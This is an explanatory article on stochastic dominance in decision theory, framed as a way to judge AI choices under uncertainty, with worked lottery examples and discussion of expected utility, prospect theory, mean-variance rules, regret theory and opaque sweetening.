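# Stochastic dominance as a test of AI decisions under uncertainty

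## What does it mean for one risky option to dominate another?

Stochastic dominance is a way to compare two risky options without knowing how much risk the chooser is willing to take. One option dominates another when it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. Researchers used forms of the idea as early as 1932, according to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*, but it came into wide use only after 1969–1970. Much of the economic theory goes back to two 1969 papers, Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* and one by Hanoch and Levy.

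The idea matters for AI because AI systems now make decisions with uncertain results. To grade such a decision, an evaluator must normally decide how cautious the system should be, and reasonable people disagree about that. Dominance seems to avoid this disagreement. Cautious and bold choosers should both reject a dominated option, so a system that picks one has apparently made a mistake by either standard.

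### Outcomes, lotteries and states

An *outcome* is what the chooser ends up with, described in every respect that matters to the choice. If a gambler would be bitter about missing a prize by one number, that bitterness is part of the outcome, so two results with the same cash value can be different outcomes. A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, which add up to one. A drug, a crop variety and a software release all count as lotteries, as long as someone can put probabilities on how they turn out. The easiest examples use money, because sums of money lie on a single scale and most people want more of it.

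For a lottery A and a level x, P(A ≥ x) is the probability that A yields an outcome at least as good as x. First-order stochastic dominance compares lotteries using only these probabilities. Statewise dominance is a simpler relation, but it requires more information, namely a list of *states*, the ways the world might turn out regardless of what the chooser does. Lottery A *statewise dominates* lottery B if A's outcome is at least as good as B's in every state and better in at least one.

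In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell illustrates the difference between the two relations with three lotteries that depend on the same card, drawn from a well-shuffled deck. Lottery A awards a scooter if the card is red, lottery B only if it is a diamond, and lottery C only if it is a club.

| Lottery | Diamond | Heart | Club | Spade | Chance of the scooter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | scooter | scooter | nothing | nothing | 1/2 |
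| B | scooter | nothing | nothing | nothing | 1/4 |
| C | nothing | nothing | scooter | nothing | 1/4 |

A statewise dominates B because the holder of A does at least as well as the holder of B whichever card comes up, and does better if it is a heart. A does not statewise dominate C, because if a club comes up, the holder of C wins a scooter and the holder of A gets nothing. But A does first-order dominate C, since the scooter is the only prize and A gives twice the chance of winning it.

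Lottery A *first-order stochastically dominates* lottery B if P(A ≥ x) is at least as high as P(B ≥ x) for every level x, and higher for some x. "Dominance" alone usually means this relation. Textbooks often write the condition with the cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability of an outcome at or below x. The inequality then flips, so the better lottery has the lower curve. Some definitions drop the clause "and higher for some x", which gives a weak form in which every lottery dominates itself. A chooser commits a *dominance violation* by taking an option that another available option dominates in the strict sense.

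Statewise dominance implies first-order dominance, provided that the states in which A does better have some chance of occurring. A reaches any given level in every state where B does, so A is at least as likely as B to reach that level. The card draw shows that first-order dominance does not imply statewise dominance.

### A pair worked in full

The scooter example has only one prize, which makes the answer obvious. A less obvious pair comes from Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*:

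- G+ pays £12 with probability 0.05, £14 with probability 0.05 and £96 with probability 0.90.
- G− pays £12 with probability 0.10, £90 with probability 0.05 and £96 with probability 0.85.

G− is the worse option because its chance of paying at least a given amount is never higher than the other option's, and for some amounts it is lower. Yet most people who face the pair choose G−, which looks attractive at a glance because two of its three prizes are large.

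| Level | Chance of reaching it with G+ | Chance of reaching it with G− | Lead of G+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| £14 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| £90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| £96 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

G+ dominates G− because it is at least as likely to reach every prize level and more likely to reach two of them. In the £90 row, the two are equal even though G+ has no £90 prize. Its £96 prize also counts as reaching £90, and is as likely as the £90 and £96 prizes of G− combined.

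The way Birnbaum builds such pairs helps explain the result. Both lotteries start from a parent that pays £12 with probability 0.10 and £96 with probability 0.90. G+ raises the £12 prize to £14 with probability 0.05, which is half of that branch. G− lowers the £96 prize to £90 with probability 0.05. G+ is therefore better than the parent, which is better than G−.

The averages agree with the ranking, as they must. G+ averages 0.05 × £12 + 0.05 × £14 + 0.90 × £96 = £87.70. G− averages 0.10 × £12 + 0.05 × £90 + 0.85 × £96 = £87.30. The 40 pence difference comes entirely from G+'s two leads in the table, 0.05 over the £2 from £12 to £14 and 0.05 over the £6 from £90 to £96. Choosing G− therefore clearly violates dominance, but it lowers the average payoff by only 40 pence. Dominance is a yes-or-no relation, so it doesn't measure how much a violation costs.

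The same check works for any two lotteries with finitely many outcomes on one scale:

1. List every outcome that either lottery can yield, once each, from worst to best.
2. At each level on the list, add up lottery A's probabilities for that outcome and everything better. Do the same for lottery B.
3. Subtract B's total from A's total at each level.
4. If no difference is negative and at least one is positive, A dominates B. If no difference is positive and at least one is negative, B dominates A. If all the differences are zero, the two lotteries give the same chances throughout. If some are positive and some negative, neither dominates.

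Only the listed levels need checking, because the chance of reaching a level changes only where one of the lotteries has an outcome. With more than two options, every pair has to be checked. A computer can mishandle ties such as the one at £90, where a rounding error in the fifteenth decimal place may make one lottery's chance appear higher. Counting in whole tickets (18 out of 20 for each lottery) avoids the problem.

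### Two equivalent characterisations

Economists usually state dominance in terms of utility. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the chooser likes better, and the *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. A is at least as likely as B to reach every level if and only if every increasing utility function gives A an expected utility at least as high as B's. For the pair above, a subtraction is enough to see it:

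EU(G+) − EU(G−) = 0.05 × [u(£14) − u(£12)] + 0.05 × [u(£96) − u(£90)]

Both brackets are positive for anyone who prefers more money to less, whether they avoid risk or seek it, and however quickly each extra pound becomes less valuable to them.

The general argument has the same shape. Let x₁, x₂, … be the outcomes in rising order. Then

EU(A) = u(x₁) + [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] × P(A ≥ x₂) + [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] × P(A ≥ x₃) + …

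When outcomes are ranked from worst to best, each step up adds to an option's expected utility the gain in utility at that step multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. If A is at least as likely as B to reach each step, then each step adds at least as much to A's expected utility as to B's.

A single utility function is enough to prove the converse. Suppose A gives a lower chance than B of clearing some level of money. MIT's lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* consider a chooser whose utility is 1 if she clears that level and 0 if she does not. Her expected utility is her chance of clearing it, so she prefers B. This chooser has no use for money beyond the threshold. Princeton University's lecture notes, also titled *Stochastic Dominance* (2007), avoid this problem with a utility function that rises steeply where A is behind and only very slightly everywhere else. So whenever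 dominance fails, some chooser who always wants more money prefers B.

The other characterisation uses states. Russell notes that when real numbers can represent the outcomes, the following two conditions are equivalent: for every level, A is at least as likely as B to reach it, and there is a single set of states on which a lottery with A's probabilities never turns out worse than a lottery with B's. This equivalence can fail for outcomes that do not fit on one scale. In the card example, it is enough to move C's winning suit from clubs to diamonds. This keeps C's chances the same and turns it into B, which A beats state by state.

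For G+ and G− the common states are 20 numbered tickets, each equally likely, with the prizes of both lotteries in rising order. Quispe-Torreblanca and his or her fellow authors are not needed to see why this works, but

 their ticket display makes it easy to see. On one ticket both lotteries pay £12. On the next, G+ pays £14 and G− pays £12. On the third, G+ pays £96 and G− pays £90. On the other 17 both pay £96. G+ is never worse and is better on two tickets, by £8 in all, which spread over 20 tickets is the 40 pence again. Writing one branch of a lottery as several branches with the same outcome, as this layout does with the £96 branch, is called *splitting*; merging them again is *coalescing*.

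The MIT notes give the general method for matching the two lotteries' results. It replaces each result of the worse lottery with the result at the same percentile of the better lottery, which is never smaller.

G+ can still turn out worse than G−. If two people draw from G+ and G− separately, the holder of G− does better 9% of the time, when G+ yields £12 or £14 and G− yields £90 or £96. The common tickets are only a way to compare probabilities, and the real states may pair the outcomes differently. A test of dominance therefore has to grade the choice regardless of its outcome.

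### Pairs that dominance leaves unranked

A certain payment of £50 gives a better chance of receiving at least £50 than a coin toss for £100 or nothing (1 against 0.5), but the coin toss gives a better chance of receiving £100 (0.5 against 0), so neither option dominates the other. This would still be true if the coin toss paid £1 million, although few people would hesitate to choose the toss. First-order dominance is a partial ordering, which means that it ranks some pairs of options but not others.

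Lecture notes from Texas A&M University (2023) describe the premise that people prefer more wealth to less as "about as weak an assumption as one can make" and still settle some choices. They call the resulting theory elegant but "not terribly useful" because, for example, one crop variety would have to do consistently better than another. This slightly overstates the requirement. The better variety can do worse in some seasons, as lottery A loses to lottery C when a club comes up, but its chance of reaching any given yield must be at least as high as the other variety's. Real crops often fail to meet even this requirement.

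Economists can rank more pairs of lotteries by also assuming that the chooser is risk-averse, meaning that each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before. Lottery A *second-order stochastically dominates* lottery B if every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who prefers more to less finds A at least as good as B. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance because it requires all expected-utility maximisers who prefer more to less, whether or not they are risk-averse, to find A at least as good as B.

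Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, describe how to check second-order dominance using expected shortage, the average amount by which a lottery falls short of a target, counting zero when it meets the target. Lottery A second-order dominates lottery B if A's expected shortage is no larger than B's at every target. With a target of £60, the certain £50 falls short by £10, and the coin toss for £100 or nothing falls short by £30 on average. The certain payment does at least as well at every other target too, so it second-order dominates the coin toss. Neither the certain £50 nor the £1 million coin toss dominates the other. At a target of £50, the certain payment has no expected shortage and the coin toss has one of £25, but at very high targets the coin toss has the smaller expected shortage.

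Second-order dominance assumes that the chooser dislikes risk, so it isn't a neutral test. A gambler who takes a coin toss for £100 over a certain £50 violates it, but his choice shows only that he likes risk.

### Why a higher average and a lower spread are not enough

Investors often compare options by their average and some measure of spread, usually the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) or its square root, the standard deviation. A has *mean-risk dominance* over B if A's average is at least as high as B's and its spread is no larger, with at least one of the two strictly better. This is easy to confuse with first-order dominance, and G+ and G− don't illustrate the difference, because G+ has both the higher average and the slightly smaller standard deviation (£24.90 against £25.13).

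A lottery can have mean-risk dominance over another without stochastically dominating it. Suppose two lotteries have normal distributions (bell curves), A with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and B with an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 20. A has mean-risk dominance because its average is higher and its standard deviation is lower. But both lotteries are equally likely to reach 110, which is one standard deviation above the average for each. A is more likely to reach any given level below 110, and B is more likely to reach any given level above it. The chance of reaching 130 is about 2.3% with B and 0.13% with A, so someone who needs 130 to pay off a debt has a good reason to take B.

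This crossing occurs for any two normal distributions with different standard deviations. In *When does one normal distribution dominate another?*, MacIver (2013) gives a short proof. For A to be at least as likely as B to reach every t, the inequality (t − μ_A)/σ_A ≤ (t − μ_B)/σ_B must hold for all t, where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. Each side is a straight line in t with slope 1/σ. Lines with different slopes always cross, so the inequality can hold everywhere only if the standard deviations are equal, in which case the option with the higher average dominates. MacIver had expected some wide distributions with high averages to dominate narrow ones with low averages, but had forgotten that the wide distribution has a greater chance of a terrible result in the lower tail. Petrová, in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance for Multivariate Normal Distribution*, credits the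 same theorem to Levy. Since two estimated standard deviations are almost never exactly equal, an evaluator who models outcomes as normal will find almost no dominated options, and one who marks down the choice of B above is penalizing an attitude to risk.

Risk-averse people do not always prefer the lottery with the smaller variance, even when the averages are equal. The Princeton notes compare a lottery that pays 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal chances to one that pays 0.1, 3 or 5.9 with equal chances. Both average 3, but the first has a variance of 5.000 and the second 5.607. Someone who values each unit up to 3 twice as much as each unit beyond it is risk-averse, yet prefers the second lottery because its expected utility is 5.033, compared with 5.000 for the first.

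An option can have first-order dominance over another and still have a larger spread. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, give the example of two tickets, each with an even chance of winning. One pays 25 or −5, and the other pays 45 or −5. The second ticket dominates, but its variance is 625 against 225 because its prize is further from the loss. A rule that scores each ticket by its average minus k times its standard deviation gives 10 − 15k for the first and 20 − 25k for the second, so it ranks the dominated ticket higher for any k above 1. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński found that a rule never ranks a dominated lottery strictly above the one that dominates it if k is at most 1 and the standard deviation is replaced with the standard semideviation, which counts only deviations below the average.

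## Why do most theories of rational choice forbid dominated choices?

A theory of choice under risk usually gives each lottery a score and recommends the highest-scoring one. Such a theory forbids dominated choices if every lottery scores higher than the lotteries it dominates. Expected utility theory and many of its rivals meet this condition.

### One proof for a family of theories

With the outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ again in rising order, subtracting the step-by-step formula for B's expected utility from the one for A's gives

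EU(A) − EU(B) = sum over i = 2, …, n of [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] × [P(A ≥ xᵢ) − P(B ≥ xᵢ)]

The first bracket is always positive for a chooser who prefers better outcomes. If A dominates B, the second bracket is never negative and is positive at least once, so A has the higher expected utility. When neither lottery dominates, the second bracket is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so which lottery has the higher expected utility depends on the chooser's attitude to risk.

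Expected utility can explain caution only by supposing that each extra pound is worth less than the one before. Some theorists wanted to allow for a person who values every pound equally and still dislikes risk. Rank-dependent theories do this with a weighting function W, which rises from W(0) = 0 to W(1) = 1 and applies to the probability of reaching a level:

RDU(A) = u(x₁) + sum over i = 2, …, n of [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] × W(P(A ≥ xᵢ))

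The difference in value between two lotteries is the same sum as before, except that the second bracket is W(P(A ≥ xᵢ)) − W(P(B ≥ xᵢ)). This bracket has the same sign as the plain difference in probabilities, so the proof holds for any increasing W.

A pessimist might use W(p) = p², which gives a coin toss for £100 a score of only 25 even if utility equals money. The pessimist scores the dominating lottery G+ at 80.2 and the dominated lottery G− at 79.5. An optimist with W(p) = √p scores them at 91.7 and 91.5. Although their scores for each lottery differ by more than 11 points, both rank G+ above G−.

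*Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* (2024) notes that rank-dependent utility includes expected utility, where W(p) = p, and Yaari's dual theory, where utility equals money. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a philosophical theory from 2013, uses the same formula. Buchak interprets the weighting function as part of what a rational person may care about, namely how much a chance of doing better makes up for a risk of doing worse, but the proof doesn't depend on that interpretation.

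Cumulative prospect theory needs one more step, because it treats gains and losses separately. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) developed the theory in *Advances in Prospect Theory* to describe how people choose. In it, the chooser measures each outcome from a reference point, such as present wealth. Gains work as above. For losses, each step down reduces the score by the value lost at that step times the weight given to the probability of doing at least that badly. A dominating lottery is never more likely to result in a given loss or worse, so its losses never reduce the score by more. The proof assumes that the chooser uses the same reference point for both lotteries. Using Tversky and Kahneman's parameter estimates, Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) calculated in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories* that the dollar versions of G+ and G− are worth $70.27 and $69.73.

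It also requires W to rise everywhere. Someone who considers only the worst possible outcome has W(p) = 0 for every p below 1, and is indifferent between G+ and G− because both can pay as little as £12. If W is flat in places, a dominated option can tie with the option that dominates it, and the chooser might then pick it by a coin toss, but it can't score higher.

### What goes wrong when each probability has its own weight

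Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory (1979) weighted the probability of each outcome separately, which breaks the proof. On the curve they later estimated, a probability of 0.1 has a weight of about 0.186. Suppose that value equals money, and compare a certain £100 with ten equally likely prizes of £91, £92 and so on up to £100. The certain payment scores 100. The ten prizes score 0.186 × (91 + 92 + … + 100), or about 178, although none of them exceeds £100. They score higher because their weights add up to 1.86 instead of 1.

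This example falls outside the scope of the 1979 theory, which covered only lotteries with at most two non-zero outcomes, but the problem also arises within that scope. A 20% chance of £100 scores 26, because a probability of 0.2 gets a weight of about 0.261. Replacing half of that chance with a 10% chance of £99 makes the lottery worse but raises its score to 37. Dividing each lottery's weights by their total, so that they add up to one, narrows the gap, but the worse lottery still scores higher, at 38 against 30.

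Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, explains the failure with a bar chart. Each prize is a column whose height is the prize and whose width is the weight of its probability, so the score is the total area. As the top prize is gradually lowered towards the next one, the area shrinks smoothly until the two prizes are equal and their columns merge. The merged column's width is the weight of the combined probability, which may differ from the sum of the two old widths. If it is larger, the score jumps up when the last penny is taken off the top prize. If it is smaller, the score drops when the lower prize is raised to equal the top one.

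A weighting function avoids both jumps only if the weight of a combined probability always equals the sum of the separate weights. A probability of 1/2 must then have a weight of 1/2, a probability of 1/10 a weight of 1/10, and so on for every fraction, so W(p) = p and the theory reduces to expected utility. Starmer's *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (2000) credits this result to Fishburn (1978) and reports that economists have widely treated it as a fatal objection to weighting probabilities one at a time.

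Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was an editing phase. Before scoring the options, the chooser looks them over and discards any that another option transparently dominates. The 20% chance of £100 then wins against its inferior copy despite the lower score. But the remedy works only if the chooser notices the dominance, and it can make choices go round in a circle. Add a certain £30 to the example:

- The 20% chance of £100 beats the inferior copy, because editing removes the copy.
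- The inferior copy beats the certain £30, by 37 to 30.
- The certain £30 beats the 20% chance of £100, by 30 to 26.

The chooser does no editing in the last two comparisons, because neither option dominates the other. The chooser obeys dominance in each pair but has no consistent ranking of the three options.

Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, avoided this problem by applying the weighting curve W to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. As Wakker, Erev and Weber describe it, he wanted to keep transforming probabilities while satisfying stochastic dominance. In Quiggin's theory, the weight of an outcome is W(chance of that outcome or better) − W(chance of something strictly better). These weights always add up to one. With the same curve as before, the ten prizes from £91 to £100 now score 94.9, which is slightly less than their average of 95.5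 and below 100. Tversky and Kahneman adopted this method in 1992 and noted that their theory no longer needed editing to satisfy dominance.

### Mean-variance rules

A penalty for spread can also favour a dominated option, as Johnstone and Lindley's two tickets showed for the standard deviation. The failure can be starker with variance. Suppose an option's score is its mean minus 0.25 times its variance. A certain £1 scores 1. An even chance of £1 or £11 has a mean of 6 and a variance of 25, so it scores 6 − 6.25 = −0.25. The rule favours the certain £1, even though the other option pays at least £1 and may pay £10 more.

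The same failure occurs with any positive penalty on variance, not just 0.25. If the penalty is c times the variance, an even chance of a bonus of d on top of the £1 adds d/2 to the mean and subtracts c × d²/4 for the variance. The penalty exceeds the benefit once d is more than 2/c, which is £8 here. A smaller c only raises this threshold. Variance counts outcomes above the mean as risk and squares their distance from it, so a large enough bonus always adds more to the penalty than to the mean.

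Mean-variance rules are popular because they are easy to calculate, and they cause no problems where such lopsided bonuses don't arise. But an evaluator can't assume that a system built to maximise a mean-variance score will avoid dominated options.

### Agreement by design

Many theories satisfy dominance partly because theorists used it to decide which theories to keep, so their number is weaker evidence for the principle than it seems. In expected utility theory, dominance follows from the independence axiom (*Deriving Rank-Dependent Expected Utility Through Probabilistic Consistency*). This axiom says that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. For example, someone who prefers £14 to £12 must also prefer a lottery with a 5% chance of £14 to one with a 5% chance of £12, if the other 95% is the same in both.

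Many people violate independence. In a pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in 1953, they prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences, but neither choice violates dominance, because in each pair one option is more likely to pay at least $1 million and the other is more likely to pay $5 million.

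From the late 1970s, economists developed theories to accommodate such choices. Starmer's survey finds that in most of these theories they gave up independence but deliberately kept monotonicity, his name for the requirement to prefer dominating lotteries. Becker and Sarin's lottery-dependent utility theory (1987) assumes little more than monotonicity and a consistent, continuous ranking. Machina wrote in 1983 that he considered any theory with separate probability weights "unacceptable as a descriptive or analytical model of behavior".

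*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2020) calls the dominance requirement "almost entirely uncontroversial" in theories of how people ought to choose. This agreement shows how strongly theorists believe in the requirement, but it isn't independent support for it. That support has to come from arguments that don't start from the theories theorists already accept.

### The argument from states

Philosophers usually derive dominance from three premises:

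1. If A turns out at least as well as B in every state, and better in some state that has a chance of occurring, then A is better than B.
2. Two options that give the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good.
3. If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, and strictly better if either comparison is strict.

Suppose that A first-order dominates B and the outcomes lie on a single scale. Then we can construct two lotteries, A* and B*, that have the same probabilities as A and B respectively, with A* no worse than B* in any state. The 20 numbered tickets for G+ and G− were an example. The first premise implies that A* is better than B*. The second implies that A is as good as A* and B is as good as B*. Given these comparisons, the third implies that A is better than B.

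Russell defends the first premise by considering how anyone would weigh the options. If A is sure to turn out at least as well as B, every reason to choose B is at least as strong a reason to choose A, so no way of trading off good results against bad ones can favour B. It is hard to see a sensible objection to this.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which is also easier to doubt. Tarsney illustrates it with a fair coin and two tickets, one paying $1 on heads and the other $2 on tails. The tails ticket is better only if it doesn't matter which side of the coin brings the money. Tarsney replies that if someone does mind, perhaps because she hates winning on tails, the description of the outcomes should include this. The two tickets' outcomes are then no longer comparable, so the tails ticket no longer dominates.

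Regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, rejects the second premise. It asks the chooser to compare the options state by state, and large gaps count for more than their size. Take two options that depend on the same roll of a die:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| Option B | £21 | £31 | £11 |

B dominates A because, when each option's three equally likely prizes are ranked from worst to best, each of B's prizes is £1 higher than A's. But if the chooser squares the gap between the two options' prizes in each state, B's two advantages of £11 add up to 242, while its one disadvantage of £19 counts for 361. She therefore chooses A to avoid the regret of getting £11 when she could have had £30.

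Salience theory, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer published in 2012, can also lead to choosing A, because it gives extra weight to states where the payoffs contrast sharply. The contrast is sharpest when the die shows 5 or 6, then 1 or 2, then 3 or 4. If each state in this order gets 0.7 times the weight of the one before, B's weighted advantage is −19 + 0.7 × 11 + 0.49 × 11, or about −5.9, so someone who follows the theory chooses A.

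Both theories still rule out statewise dominated options, because no state favours the dominated option. They can allow stochastically dominated choices because of how the options' payoffs are matched across states. If a separate die decides each option, a regret-averse chooser obeys dominance. Two independent copies of A would balance exactly, since each is as likely as the other to win by any given amount. B is a copy of A with £1 added to each prize, so the chooser prefers B.

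Regret theory also gives up the third premise. Suppose three options pay £10, £20 and £30 in different orders across three equally likely states: (10, 20, 30), (20, 30, 10) and (30, 10, 20). If an option's advantage or disadvantage in each state counts as the square of the payoff gap, the first option beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, although all three give the same chances of the same prizes.

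Tarsney also argues, more informally, that for any feature someone might cite in favour of a dominated option, the dominating option is at least as likely to be that choiceworthy. This is persuasive if an option's merits depend only on how good its possible outcomes are and how probable each one is. A defender of regret would say that A has a different feature that B lacks, which is that A never leaves her £19 behind. We can answer her by adding regret to the description of the outcomes, but B's £11 might then be worse than A's £10, in which case her choice of A would no longer violate dominance.

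### The argument from rewriting lotteries

Birnbaum and Navarrete give a derivation that does not use states. They treat a lottery as a written list of branches, each with a prize and a probability, and assume three properties of the chooser's preferences. *Outcome monotonicity* means that raising the prize on one branch, with everything else unchanged, makes the lottery better. *Coalescing* means that merging branches with the same prize does not change the lottery's value. *Transitivity* is the third premise above.

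These are enough to get from G+ to G− in four steps:

1. Lower the £14 branch of G+ to £12. The lottery gets worse, by outcome monotonicity.
2. Merge the two £12 branches, each with probability 0.05, into one with probability 0.10. The value stays the same, by coalescing. This is the parent lottery from which Birnbaum builds the pair.
3. Split the £96 branch into one with probability 0.05 and one with 0.85. Again the value stays the same.
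4. Lower the smaller £96 branch to £90. The lottery gets worse and is now G−.

By transitivity, G+ then ranks above G−. The same method works whenever one lottery dominates another and both have finitely many outcomes on one scale. We can split the branches of both lotteries until they match in probability when ranked from worst to best, then lower the dominant lottery's prizes one branch at a time until it becomes the dominated one.

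The derivation also shows where a theory goes wrong. The mean-variance rule breaks outcome monotonicity, since replacing a certain £1 with an even chance of £1 or £11 lowers the score. Separate probability weights break coalescing, because two branches of 0.1 have a combined weight of 0.372, while a single branch of 0.2 has a weight of 0.261. Quiggin's weights satisfy coalescing. If the top branch has probability p and the next has probability q, their weights are W(p) and W(p + q) − W(p), which add up to W(p + q), the weight of the merged branch. Birnbaum's own models, which aim to describe people's actual choices, drop coalescing on purpose.

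Coalescing is very hard to reject as a principle of rationality. A 5% chance of £96 and a further 85% chance of £96 are a 90% chance of £96, so someone who pays to have it written one way pays only for a change in wording. But a list of branches doesn't show which states produce which prizes. Using such a list to compare real options assumes that only the prizes and their probabilities matter, which regret theory denies. The second derivation therefore relies on the main disputed premise of the first.

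### What "almost any theory" covers

The claim that almost any theory forbids dominated choices is exact for lotteries with known probabilities and finitely many outcomes, all ranked on one scale from worse to better. A chooser never takes a dominated option among such lotteries if she ranks them consistently by their probabilities and outcomes alone, and always counts a lottery as better when one of its prizes improves. Expected utility theory with an increasing utility function satisfies these premises. So do Yaari's theory, Buchak's theory and cumulative prospect theory with a fixed reference point, if their utility and weighting functions rise everywhere. Some philosophers dispute the premises for outcomes that are infinite or can't be compared.

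Some theories allow dominated choices. These include models that weight each probability separately without an editing step, mean-variance scores, Birnbaum's descriptive models, and regret and salience theory when the options depend on the same events. Few people would defend most of these as accounts of rational choice. Regret theory is the main reason to say that almost all theories of rational choice forbid dominated choices, rather than all of them, because Loomes and Sugden proposed it as a theory of rational choice.

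## When does the principle fail or not apply?

Both arguments for dominance rely on the assumption that the outcomes lie on one scale from worse to better. Many real outcomes don't, and the usual definition can then give a clearly wrong answer.

### Outcomes that do not fit on one scale

Russell describes a writer, Inga, who is choosing between two coffee shops. She wants good coffee and a calm room. Having both is better than having only one, and having one is better than neither. But she can't rank coffee alone against calm alone, and she doesn't think they're equally good.

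The Percolator offers both whenever it is open, but a third of the time the owner has closed it without warning, and Inga would then lose most of her writing day. Quixote's is always open. A third of the time it offers both, a third of the time the barista burns the coffee, and a third of the time a church group fills the room.

The Percolator has a 2/3 chance of giving Inga both coffee and calm, against 1/3 at Quixote's. Each shop has a 2/3 chance of an outcome at least as good as coffee alone, and a 2/3 chance of one at least as good as calm alone. Each is certain to give an outcome at least as good as neither. So the Percolator dominates by the usual definition, although it is the only shop that could ruin Inga's day by giving her neither. If she assigns a utility of 10 to both, 9 to either one alone and 0 to neither, the expected utility is 6.7 at the Percolator and 9.3 at Quixote's.

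The mistake is to compare chances only for thresholds that match a single outcome. "At least one of the two" is also a threshold, and no single outcome matches it. Russell's repair uses *upward-closed sets*. A set of outcomes is upward-closed if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains every outcome that is at least as good. Lottery A dominates lottery B if A is at least as likely as B to land in every such set, and more likely to land in some. Inga's four outcomes have five upward-closed sets, leaving out the empty one:

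| Set of outcomes | Percolator | Quixote's |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Both, coffee only | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both, calm only | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both, coffee only, calm only | 2/3 | 1 |
| All four | 1 | 1 |

The usual definition checks every row except the fourth, the one where Quixote's is ahead. If we include that row, neither shop dominates the other. This is the right result, because the choice depends on how bad a lost day would be. The false verdict would also have disappeared if Inga had ranked coffee alone against calm alone, in either order, because Quixote's would then be certain to do at least as well as the lower-ranked of the two, while the Percolator would have only a 2/3 chance.

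When finitely many outcomes lie on one scale, the repair changes nothing, because every upward-closed set then consists of some outcome and everything better. When some outcomes can't be compared, the number of upward-closed sets can grow quickly. Ten outcomes have 1,024 such sets if no two of them can be compared. Russell also gives a definition that avoids listing the sets. A dominates B if their outcomes can be paired, as on the 20 tickets for G+ and G−, so that A's outcome is never worse than B's. For lotteries with finitely many outcomes the two definitions agree, and a computer can search for a pairing by linear programming. No pairing works for the Percolator, because its 1/3 chance of "neither" must be paired with outcomes at Quixote's, which are all better.

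Stochastic dominance can also fail when the scale of value is infinite. In one of Russell's examples, Heaven and Hell each have uncountably many circles. The probabilities are so spread out that even someone who is sure to go to Heaven has zero probability of reaching any given circle of it or a better one. By the usual definition, certain Hell then does at least as well as certain Heaven. Another example also defeats the definition that uses upward-closed sets, but neither problem arises with finitely many outcomes. An infinite payoff doesn't cause trouble by itself. Suppose one option has a 90% chance of an infinitely good result, another has a 10% chance, and both otherwise give nothing. The first option stochastically dominates the second, even though their expected values are both infinite and therefore equal. Tarsney lists this tie among the failures of expected value.

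### Opaque sweetening

Russell's repair doesn't resolve a harder case. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers someone who has no preference between two items and still has none after a small improvement to either. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* presents his case with vouchers for a ski holiday and a beach holiday. The chooser can't decide between the holidays, and adding a dollar to one of them doesn't settle her choice. She doesn't regard them as exactly equal, because a dollar would break an exact tie.

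A coin toss now decides which voucher goes into which of two closed boxes, and the right-hand box also gets a dollar. She may take one box:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | ski | beach |
| Right box | beach + $1 | ski + $1 |

The right box dominates the left under both the usual definition and the repaired one, because it gives the same chances of the same holidays plus a dollar. Yet however the coin landed, she doesn't prefer the right box's contents to the left's. Philosophers call this *opaque sweetening*, because the improvement goes to an option whose contents the chooser can't see. The dispute is over the second premise of the argument from states, that two options with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good.

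*Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (Schoenfield 2014) argues that the chooser may take either box. Its example is a donor who must drive east or west to deliver money to one of two charities, but has forgotten which office is where. One charity feeds homeless people, the other teaches art, and neither gift would be better than the other. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would welcome a lift. Schoenfield thinks the donor may still go west, and that a rule requiring the donor to go east belongs to "an elegant theory that doesn't track anything of actual importance". She argues that we care about expected value only because we care about value, and the donor already knows that going east will not bring about a better outcome.

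Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, reach the same conclusion by extending statewise dominance. They hold that an option is permissible if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Both boxes meet this condition. They contrast this with a case where a single closed box contains one of the vouchers, and the agent chooses whether to take the box with or without a dollar. The probabilities are the same as before, but taking the dollar is better in every state, so refusing it is a mistake.

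Bales and colleagues also vary the odds. Suppose the ski voucher goes into the right box only if a die shows six. With the single box, the chooser should still take the dollar, whatever the odds on the vouchers. With two boxes, the dominance disappears, because the left box now has a 5/6 chance of the ski holiday and the right box only 1/6. They find it suspicious that a requirement to take the right box should depend on even odds. A defender of dominance can answer that uneven odds also make the chooser weigh different chances of two holidays she can't compare.

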